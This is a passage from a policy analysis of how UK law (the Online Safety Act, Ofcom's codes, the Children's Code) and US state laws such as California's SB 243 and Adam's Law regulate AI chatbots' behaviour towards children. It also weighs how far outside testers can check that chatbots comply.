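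These duties are broad, and Ofcom's codes of practice turn them into specific measures. Before the codes were final, Ofcom published an open letter about generative AI that gave examples of measures that would help, such as naming a person accountable for compliance and having a content moderation function. Ofcom could confirm that a company has both without reading any conversations.

Ofcom drafts each code and consults on it, then sends it to the Secretary of State, who can direct changes on limited grounds. Either House of Parliament then has 40 days to reject it. The latest amendments reached the Secretary of State on 16 November 2026, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Australia's Parliament had no such veto over its industry codes.

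Section 49 of the Act gives a safe harbour to providers that follow a code. Departing from a code is not in itself a breach, but the provider must record what it did instead and explain how this meets the duty.

In practice, UK companies also meet their duty largely by following codes. The main difference from Australia is that Ofcom writes the codes, so they do not depend on what industry associations are willing to propose, although companies can still press their case during consultation. An Australian industry code binds the whole sector, while a UK code is optional but gives complete protection to a company that follows it.

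The safe harbour gives companies certainty, but it weakens their incentive to do more than the code recommends. It also limits what behavioural evidence can prove. If a social network took every measure in the relevant code, a recording of its chatbot giving a child instructions for self-harm would show a serious failure but would not prove a breach of the duty. It is therefore important whether the code covers such failures, and codes written for posts and takedowns may barely address how a model replies.

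In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator cannot begin enforcement until a code exists, because it cannot measure a company's response without one. He said Ofcom had taken on about 450 people for online safety and spent a year and a half writing codes.

Ofcom has strong powers to find out what companies are doing. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act, it can demand any information it needs for its online safety work, including information a company must create for the request. It can also require a company to let it remotely observe a test of the company's systems and algorithms. Under section 104, it can appoint an outside expert (a "skilled person" in the Act) to report on a company at the company's expense.

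These powers could overcome some of the obstacles an ordinary tester faces. For example, Ofcom could ask for the results of 30,000 test conversations, or have an expert examine the probabilities a model assigns to harmful replies. But Ofcom decides whether to use these powers, and the Act does not generally give researchers or parents a right to see the results or repeat the tests. In 2025 Parliament also gave ministers the power to make regulated services share information with independent researchers, which could eventually help.

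The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with more than £180 million of such revenue, and a company with £10 billion could be fined up to £1 billion. Australia's maximum for breaches of its codes was a fixed sum. Ofcom can also ask a court to order other companies to withdraw their services from an offender or block access to it. Only Ofcom can enforce the duties. It cannot resolve individual complaints, but Woodhouse notes that it can use them as evidence about whether a service is doing enough.

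### Which chatbots the Act covers

A general-purpose assistant with web search is covered by the Act's search duties because it searches more than one website. It is less clear how those duties apply when the assistant answers from its model alone, as it may for most of a long conversation about someone's feelings. The Act regulates what people encounter through search results, and those answers may not include any.

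The assistant without web search or sharing is the clearest gap, since it falls outside the Act as long as it cannot generate pornography.

A companion app is covered by the Act as a user-to-user service if users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. If each person talks only to a character that the company provides, the app is probably outside the Act unless it produces pornography. The pornography rules that Ofcom describes concern images, video and audio, so an app that exchanges only sexual text may not be covered. Australia's code, by contrast, expressly includes written descriptions.

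A chatbot built into a social network is part of a regulated service, and Ofcom treats AI-generated content that users share there like any other post. The chatbot's private replies are harder to classify. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot controlled by the provider itself counts as regulated content at all. If it does not, a dangerous reply could trigger the safety duties only after the user shares it. The definition of illegal content is also awkward to apply to text written by software, because many crimes depend on what a person knew or intended.

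These definitions led Ofcom not to investigate the standalone version of Grok, and ministers have used the case to argue for changing them.

### The power to close the gap

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit priority offences. Section 248 creates this power by adding section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Lawyers call it a Henry VIII power, because a minister can use it to change an act of Parliament without a new act.

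The new section defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. This would cover nearly every chatbot on the market, as well as search engines with AI summaries. Ministers can narrow the definition by exempting some kinds of service or setting a threshold, such as a minimum size. They can also let Ofcom write a code of practice for these services and extend its existing powers to them, including its powers to demand information and impose fines.

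In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the government justified the power by arguing that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks and may need their own duties. It said it could not write detailed duties into the bill because it did not yet have evidence about which measures would work, and it did not want to wait for another suitable bill. This is a reasonable defence, but taking the power this way meant that Parliament voted before anyone knew which chatbots it would cover.

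The most important limit on this power is that section 216A refers to the Act's illegal-content duties but not its children's safety duties. Encouraging someone to kill themselves is a crime in the UK, so the regulations could cover a chatbot that does this. But it is usually legal for a chatbot to give tips on hiding an eating disorder from one's parents, or to encourage a lonely child to depend on it. A social network has duties to protect children from pro-anorexia posts, but regulations under this power could not simply impose the same duties on a standalone assistant.

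The table shows where this leaves the test services.

| Test service | Under the Act now | If ministers use the new power |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with web search | Covered as a search service, with some doubt about replies that do not use search | Could have clear duties on illegal replies |
| Assistant without search or sharing | Not covered, if it cannot generate pornography | Could have duties on illegal content only |
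| Companion app | Depends on whether it has sharing, search or pornography | Could have duties on illegal content in every form |
| Chatbot in a social network | Covered, with some doubt about private replies | Could have clear duties on illegal replies |

The government is consulting on how to use the power from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport asks which services to cover and what to require of them. The consultation includes image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Reuters (2026), in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots*, reported that ministers have decided to close the gap, are asking how to do so, and propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom.

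The department plans to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027, and Ofcom may then need to write or adapt a code. The illegal-content duties came into force about 17 months after the original Act became law in October 2023. A similar delay would leave the standalone assistant without these duties until well into 2028. Ministers could shorten the delay by relying on Ofcom's existing measures, but those might suit chatbots less well.

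### Baroness Kidron's criminal offences

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who founded the children's rights charity 5Rights, wanted Parliament to act at once. She proposed criminal offences for companies that supply dangerous chatbots, and the House of Lords approved them on 18 March 2026.

One proposal appears in full in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a copy of the official record. It would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, threatening national security or encouraging activity that threatens public safety. It would also have been an offence to supply a chatbot without first assessing these risks, or to fail to act on a risk the provider had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the proposals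 for users under 18 also covered content harmful to children, including pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

Kidron objected that the government's alternative dealt only with illegal content, did not define a chatbot, gave families no recourse when a chatbot harmed a child, and did not address enforcement or parliamentary oversight. Her objection about illegal content is the strongest, and the final text of section 216A supports it. Her objection about oversight is overstated, because both Houses must approve the regulations, although they cannot amend them. On enforcement, the power allows ministers to give Ofcom its usual tools but does not require them to.

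Kidron's offences also had a serious problem. The main offence applied to a chatbot that "produces" the forbidden content and set no minimum rate, but almost any general-purpose model will eventually produce a bad answer if enough people ask. To show that the danger was real, Kidron cited a test in which eight of ten chatbots would help plan attacks. That result also suggests that most of the market could have been committing a crime on the first day. Prosecutors would have had to decide which suppliers deserved to be charged.

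However, the same wording would have made a breach unusually easy to check. A parent or researcher with a saved conversation would have had direct evidence of the main offence, without needing to prove that the company's systems were inadequate. None of the codes or duties in force in Australia or the UK treats a single reply this way. A narrower offence, with a stated failure rate or a defence for companies that had tested properly, might have kept some of this advantage, but Parliament never drafted one.

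MPs rejected the proposals on 14 April (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). The government offered a progress report instead. In the Lords two days later, Kidron called this "process not action" (Parallel Parliament). The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, replied that they agreed on the aim but differed over the most effective and enforceable way to achieve it. Peers then voted by 121 to 115 against insisting on the offences. All but four of the 121 were Labour peers (UK Parliament, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill*, division list).

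The progress report is due by 31 December 2026. Ministers could have avoided the report by laying draft regulations before then, but the consultation runs past that date.

Parliament was willing to create offences for tools with a more obviously harmful purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes new crimes of making or supplying software made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. A criminal penalty is easier to defend when the product has little other use. A general-purpose assistant has many legitimate uses, and its supplier may have tried hard to prevent the harmful ones.

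### Specific rules for children

The government is also planning rules for children's use of chatbots that would apply whether or not the content is illegal. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 lets ministers require online services to block children or turn off particular features for them. In June the government said it would bar under-18s from chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play and require other chatbots to restrict "intimate functionalities", according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). In July it added that chatbots would have to introduce breaks for users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

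A tester can check whether a chatbot imposes a break by using a child's account and timing the session. The ban on romantic role-play will be harder to apply because of the word "primarily". A general-purpose assistant that will play a boyfriend when asked does not primarily offer romance, so it would fall under the weaker rule on intimate features, and officials will have to define those features.

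These plans show how far the UK has moved from a pure duty of care. The original Act requires providers to find and reduce many kinds of risk, but when ministers became worried about a particular chatbot feature, they turned to specific rules.

### The Age Appropriate Design Code

The Age Appropriate Design Code, also known as the Children's Code, can apply to a chatbot that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover. Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which began as an amendment by Kidron, required the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, to write this code of standards for online services that children are likely to use. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt.

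The code applies to most commercial online services that use personal data and that children are likely to use, even if adults are the main audience. It applies whether or not a service searches the web or lets users talk to each other. A chatbot handles account details and whatever a child types into it, so all four test services could fall under the code. Preventive or counselling services are exempt. An app built specifically to provide online counselling might qualify for this exception, but a general companion app would be unlikely to.

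The code has 15 standards.

| Standard | What it asks of a service, in brief |
|---|---|
| Best interests of the child | Make them a primary consideration in design |
| Data protection impact assessments | Assess and reduce the risks to children |
| Age-appropriate application | Establish users' ages as reliably as the risks require, or protect everyone as if they were children |
| Transparency | Explain the use of data in words that children understand |
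| Detrimental use of data | Do not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing |
| Policies and community standards | Follow the service's own published rules |
| Default settings | Set privacy to high unless there is a compelling reason not to |
| Data minimisation | Collect only the data needed for the features a child is using |
| Data sharing | Do not disclose children's data without a compelling reason |
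| Geolocation | Keep location tracking off by default |
| Parental controls | Make it obvious to children when a parent is monitoring them |
| Profiling | Keep it off by default, and protect children from its harmful effects |
| Nudge techniques | Do not steer children into giving up data or privacy |
| Connected toys and devices | Apply the code to these products too |
| Online tools | Give children easy ways to use their data rights and report concerns |

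The data protection impact assessment is the main document a provider must produce. The provider describes what data it collects and why, consults children and parents where appropriate, and considers whether it needs the data. It then identifies the risks to children and decides how to reduce them. The code's examples of risks extend well beyond privacy to access to harmful content, compulsive use and damage to self-esteem. A provider following the code should therefore consider emotional dependence, which Australia's codes leave out. If it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

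This is still process evidence, and providers do not have to publish it. The regulator can demand the assessment, as it did when it investigated Snap's chatbot, but a provider can complete a careful assessment and still have a chatbot that behaves badly.

The standard on published rules is more useful to an outside tester. If a company promises that its chatbot will not engage in sexual role-play with under-18s, then under the code it should keep that promise. A tester can compare the chatbot's replies with the company's own stated rule. The drawback is that a company can protect itself by promising less.

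The regulator and the courts must take the children's design code into account when it is relevant to a case, though a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. A company that ignores the code will find it harder to show that it used children's data fairly, as the UK's main data protection law requires. The maximum fine for breaking that law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain to the regulator about the use of their own data and sue for compensation if a breach harms them. The Online Safety Act gives them no equivalent right to sue.

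The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the code's legal basis by adding a duty to data protection legislation itself. Services that children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support them when deciding how to handle personal data. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* explains that ministers gained the power in 2026 to set the age at which a child may consent to an online service's use of personal data anywhere from 13 to 16. The age was previously fixed at 13. Raising it would affect only services that rely on consent, and data protection law gives companies other grounds for using data.

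It is hard to say how far data protection law can control what a chatbot writes. When a chatbot answers a child, it uses the child's message, which is often personal data. A regulator could argue that a reply encouraging self-harm uses that data unfairly or to the child's detriment. This argument fits the code's wording reasonably well, but judging chatbot replies would be far from a privacy regulator's usual work. The code is much easier to apply to a companion app that stores a child's confessions and uses them to keep the child talking.

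### The argument over Ofcom's caution

By late 2026, even the people who had designed the Online Safety Act were unhappy with how it was working. Several gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November, and *The Online Safety Act* (2026) is the uncorrected transcript.

Sir Jeremy Wright still preferred a duty of care to a list of rules that would soon go out of date. He thought the problem was that Ofcom was not prepared to do as much as the Act allows. Lorna Woods admitted that she had expected Ofcom to go further without explicit instructions from Parliament. But she warned against starting again, because enforcement had only just begun and companies would have less reason to comply with the present law while they waited for a new one.

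Section 10 of the Act requires companies to prevent people from encountering certain illegal content. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, takes this to mean that they must look for the content without waiting for someone to report it. He complained that Ofcom had told the committee in writing that the Act contains no such obligation. He contrasted the Act with Canada's new online safety bill, which expressly says that companies do not have to scan proactively.

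Ofcom says the law slows it down. In written evidence quoted in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), it said it must consult, base its decisions on robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond before it rules against them. Smith, an internet lawyer and long-standing critic of the Act, thinks this fairly describes what happens when Parliament hands so much to a regulator. He argues that these safeguards are necessary because companies must be able to predict what the law requires of them. A regulator could act faster if it were free to punish any company that displeased it, but the result would be much worse.

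Smith also points out that the Act covers far more than the large platforms that dominate the debate. The government estimated that it would apply to 25,000 UK providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. A bold reading of the duty that suits a large social network could be unworkable for a volunteer-run forum. Because companies carry out their duties by removing or restricting what people post, a vague rule can lead them to suppress lawful speech.

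The witnesses' complaint and Smith's reply are both about services that host other people's words. A social network checks its users' speech when it scans for illegal posts, but a chatbot company that filters its model's replies is checking its own product's output. The free-speech objection is therefore somewhat weaker for chatbots, though filters can still deny adults lawful information. This makes Collins's reading easier to defend for chatbots than for the services he was discussing.

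Smith's demand for clarity still applies. He notes that Schedule 4 of the Act requires the measures in Ofcom's codes to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve in practice. If Ofcom writes a chatbot code to that standard, the code could specify which situations a company must test, how often and with what result. An outside tester could use the same text to check the chatbot.

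## US state laws on chatbots

American states have mostly passed short statutes that regulate specific chatbot behaviours rather than impose a general duty of care. California's first chatbot law, SB 243, has fewer than a thousand words of operative text, and much of it concerns notices that companies must display on screen. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state laws on companion chatbots. The New York, California and Hawaii laws are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

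### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Ways of meeting those needs include showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a provider cannot avoid it just by marketing the product as something else.

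The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and standalone voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or give replies likely to stir emotion.

The table shows how far someone outside the company could check each requirement.

| Requirement | Can an outsider check it? |
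|---|---|
| Warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Yes, by opening the app |
| Tell users they are talking to AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | Partly. A test account shows whether a notice appears, but not whether the law requires one |
| Publish details of a protocol for suicidal users | Yes, on the company's website |
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, as part of that protocol | Partly. A test account can find failures, but only many tests can show that they are rare |
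| Tell known minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them of this and to take a break every three hours | Yes, with a child's account and one long session |
| Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing known minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct | Not from a test account alone, because the law sets no pass mark |
| Use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking | Only from company records |
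| Report the number of crisis referrals to the state each year | The state will publish the number, but only company records can confirm it |

Of the rules on long conversations, the break reminder is the easiest to test. A tester can open an account as a fourteen-year-old, chat for a little over three hours and check whether the notice appears. The only real ambiguity is in the word "continuing". Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the law does not say how long a pause must be before the three-hour count restarts.

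Whether a company took "reasonable measures" is much harder to test. Suppose the same tester sends 300 messages and the chatbot once tells the supposed child to engage in sexual conduct. This is a serious failure, but the law requires reasonable measures to prevent such replies, and a company with good filters could argue that it took them. Even 300 safe replies would not show what measures the company took.

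The suicide protocol raises a similar difficulty. A company may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol that includes referrals to a crisis service. If the chatbot misses a veiled message about suicide, the company could say that it maintained a protocol, which failed on this occasion. The requirement to publish details helps a little, because a tester can compare the chatbot's replies with what the company says it does, but a company might satisfy it with only two paragraphs.

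The annual reports begin on 1 July 2027 and go to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from them online. Each report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the company's protocols for responding to suicidal users. The law does not allow it to include anything else, so the public will not learn how many conversations the company had or how many suicidal users it missed. A company's referrals could double because it improved its detection, gained users or had more users in distress.

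A person who suffers an injury because of a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law does not appoint a regulator to enforce its rules. A university researcher who finds a missing reminder has excellent evidence of the chatbot's behaviour but usually cannot sue, because the researcher has not been injured.

### New York, Washington, Oregon and the rest

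New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Providers must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The rule applies whether or not anyone would be misled, so a tester can check compliance without making a judgement about that. The other main duty is vaguer, as New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service.

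In October 2026 New York added wider restrictions on chatbots' behaviour with children, as ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported.

Washington's HB 2225, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on 24 March 2026, is stricter than SB 243 in several ways that can be observed with a test account. Every user must see a notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. Their protocols must cover eating disorders as well as self-harm, and include reasonable measures to stop chatbots from describing how to commit self-harm. A chatbot's tips on hiding an eating disorder from one's parents could therefore matter under Washington law, but could not easily be regulated under the UK's new power over AI services.

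Washington also lets injured people sue, a provision the Washington Liability Reform Coalition asked Ferguson to veto. The coalition argued that defining the standards through private lawsuits, without rules from an agency, could leave companies unsure how to comply (Axios, *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*, 2026). This is a fair worry about phrases like "reasonable measures", but a weak one about a requirement as specific as an hourly notice. In Oregon, removing private lawsuits would leave the act unenforced, because the state's attorney general has no power to enforce it (Miller Nash, *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*).

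Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) contains unusually concrete rules about emotional manipulation. When a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating emotional dependence on the child or responding with guilt or loneliness when the child wants to leave. A tester can say goodbye to a companion app a hundred times and record its replies. The result would not settle whether the company's measures were reasonable, but the company would have difficulty justifying 40 guilt-inducing replies.

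| Law | In force | Who enforces it | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington's HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and injured people | Remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
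| Oregon's SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Connecticut has gone furthest towards judging a chatbot by what it does. According to Tobey and colleagues, a company there may not offer a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Under this wording, a recording of a harmful conversation is strong evidence of a violation, and good internal procedures are not an obvious defence. Publishing a failure would also make later failures easier to foresee. The drawback is that the wording could cover most of the market, as Baroness Kidron's proposed offences in the UK could have done.

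On 11 August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules to clarify vague terms in the state's law. The rules list factors for judging whether a company's measures were reasonable, including how effective the available safeguards are and how well the company tests, monitors and fixes its chatbot. They would give companies a better idea of what to do, but most of the evidence they call for would be in company files.

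### Whether a general-purpose assistant counts

Web search makes no difference to coverage under these definitions, so the first two test services are treated alike. Whether SB 243 covers an assistant such as ChatGPT depends mainly on whether the assistant can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. OpenAI's own estimate of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT can't. The exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots that have no other use. When Newsom signed the law, CalMatters (2025) named ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the law would regulate. The provider of an assistant that remembers nothing between conversations could more easily argue that the assistant cannot sustain a relationship.

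Washington's definition is similar but leaves out "social needs". The law firm Hunton's summary, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, lists "general virtual assistants" among the exclusions, but the statute's wording is narrower. It covers only standalone voice-controlled devices that do not form relationships or provoke emotional responses, so it does not exclude assistants on phones or websites.

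Assistants can fall outside Oregon's definition much more easily. It covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant that waits for the user to bring up feelings is probably not covered. New York's earlier definition has much the same elements, and also excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for research, technical assistance or efficiency.

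Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader wording, which covers bots that simulate human conversation. According to Orrick's summary, Idaho's version applies to a system that "primarily" simulates human conversation. Most people would say this describes ChatGPT, but a provider could argue that its assistant primarily writes, searches and codes.

| Test service | California and Washington | New York and Oregon | The five states with broader wording |
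|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, with or without web search | Probably covered if it remembers users | Probably not covered, unless it starts emotional conversations | Probably covered, with some doubt over "primarily" |
| Companion app | Covered | Covered if it remembers users and raises emotional topics | Covered |
| Chatbot in a social network | Probably covered if it remembers users | Depends on how the company designed it | Probably covered |

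Critics say the industry wanted it to be hard to tell which chatbots the laws cover. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), an NPR report published by OPB, found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many of the state bills. It also reported that some laws passed in 2026 contain language that will exempt most popular chatbots. This criticism fits Oregon's definition well. It applies less well to the definitions in California and Washington, which Gluck thinks may cover tutors and assistants whose main purpose is not companionship.

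A broad definition also has drawbacks. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that people often use all-purpose services in companion-like ways. A definition based on use therefore covers nearly every assistant, including those a user opens only for help with a spreadsheet. This matters little if the law requires only a brief notice, but a good deal if it requires providers to monitor conversations for signs of distress.

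### Stronger duties and audits in California

Newsom vetoed a stronger bill on the day he signed SB 243. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have banned companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. According to DLA Piper (2025), Newsom objected that such broad prohibitions might amount to a ban on children using chatbots at all. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. Connecticut has since passed a law with a similar test, so companies will soon learn whether it amounts to a ban in practice.

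SB 243 was stronger in draft. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes a July 2025 version that would have required regular third-party audits and public summaries of the findings. DLA Piper's note lists audits among the law's requirements, but the enacted text does not include them. James Steyer of the child advocacy group Common Sense Media called the final version "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. He had reason to be disappointed, because the audits were the only part of the bill that would have let outsiders examine a company's records.

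Campaigners tried again in 2026 with the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a proposed ballot measure that would have required independent audits and sent the reports to the state. The California Chamber of Commerce argued in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) that the legislature was a better place than the ballot to strike a balance. It called Senator Stephen Padilla's SB 1119 an important step in the right direction but opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Legislators set aside a companion bill, AB 2023, on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026).

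Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably covers many general-purpose assistants.

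The law combines a duty of care with specific rules. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company that allows children to use it must assess the risks to them and take measures that "reasonably mitigate" those risks. The assessment must summarise the company's evaluations and describe its methods, and a company that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. Each substantial modification requires an assessment, so the latest one should describe the model that children use. The company keeps the assessment and publishes only a "high-level" child safety policy.

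The specific rules are easier to check. By default, a child's account must limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day, turn off push notifications and disable memory of past conversations. The memory rules are looser from age 16. Only a parent can change these settings. A tester with a child's account could check the session limit, daily limit and memory setting in an afternoon. But the daily limit covers only chatbots controlled by the same company, so a child could use one for two hours and then switch to another company's chatbot.

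Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. These include encouraging disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, using disproportionate flattery and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Testers can compare replies with this written list, which gives them most of what they need to verify safety behaviour, but the law again sets no acceptable failure rate.

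Under the law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child direct access to a crisis helpline, or do both. Lecher describes the law as requiring companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text lets them provide the helpline instead. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

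Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder to take a break. The deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, because California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year and Adam's Law sets no later date for it. The replacement rules start on 1 July 2027. As the two laws are written, no California chatbot statute will require companies to remind children to take a break during those six months.

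Audits survived this time, but in a limited form. A company must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then another every two years. It also needs one before releasing a modification that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The auditor must be independent and can see all documents reasonably necessary for the work. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption addresses the American Innovators Network's complaint, recorded in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*, that such rules would burden startups disproportionately. It probably also covers most dedicated companion apps, the products that originally worried legislators most.

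The law defines the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems". The report must document the company's own tests of its safeguards, but the auditor does not have to run new ones or even send the chatbot a message. The audit therefore provides mostly evidence about the company's processes. It is still better than the company's own account because, in one version of the rules, the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. That version applies only if a separate bill, AB 1405, does not take effect by 1 January 2027. Newsom approved two bills on standards for AI audits the same day he signed Adam's Law, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

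The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit report, which the company must post within 90 days. The company must also send a fuller summary to the attorney general, who can demand the whole report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required a yearly public report on the audits and given researchers access to them. Dropping these provisions removed outsiders' best chance to repeat an auditor's work.

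Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a missing safeguard affected 10,000 children, the maximum penalty for negligence would be $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue over breaches of the main safety duties, though emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Unlike SB 243, the law does not guarantee them at least $1,000 per violation.

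### The design code and free speech

California has tried before to make companies assess risks to children, but the courts stopped it. In 2022 the legislature passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, modelled on the UK's code. The act required companies to write a data protection impact assessment before offering a new service that children were likely to use. The assessment had to cover, among other things, whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The company then had to make a timed plan to reduce or remove the risks before children could use the service.

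NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the Act under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked it in September 2023. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the block on the impact assessments.

The court applied strict scrutiny for two reasons. A company writing an assessment has to give its opinion on whether its service might harm children, which is a contested question, and the government generally cannot compel people to express opinions. The company then has to act on that opinion by restricting content, which makes it a censor on the state's behalf. A law survives strict scrutiny only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Protecting children is such an interest, but the judges thought that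 California could have encouraged voluntary filters, educated families or enforced existing criminal laws instead.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the block on most of the remaining provisions because the lower court had not examined the full range of situations they would cover. Freeman reconsidered the case and blocked the entire Act again in March 2025. She reasoned that a law covering services children are "likely" to use depends on what those services contain. California appealed again.

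The ruling on impact assessments is a serious obstacle to adopting the UK's duty of care in the United States. An American court could find the same two problems in the UK's Online Safety Act, because the risk assessments it requires also cover legal content. Laws are easier to defend when they make a company state a plain fact about its product, such as that a chatbot is a machine. Free-speech law therefore gives American legislators a reason to write narrow rules, which are also the easiest for outsiders to check.

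Adam's Law will probably test how far this reasoning extends, because it too requires a company to assess harm to children and act on what it finds. California can argue that the law targets severe harms from the design of the company's own product, whereas the design code required websites to judge other people's articles and videos. That difference is real, but a chatbot's replies are also words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to decide at that early stage that a companion chatbot's output was protected speech. If higher courts decide that it is, the rules against flattery and romantic talk could be more likely to be struck down than the session limits.

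### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 in July. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a national law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

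An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and most of the twelve companion chatbot laws passed after the order was issued. In June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a gap left by Congress. OPB reported in September that no federal law yet governed AI systems or their developers. Chatbot rules for children are also among the state AI laws that federal politicians are least willing to attack.

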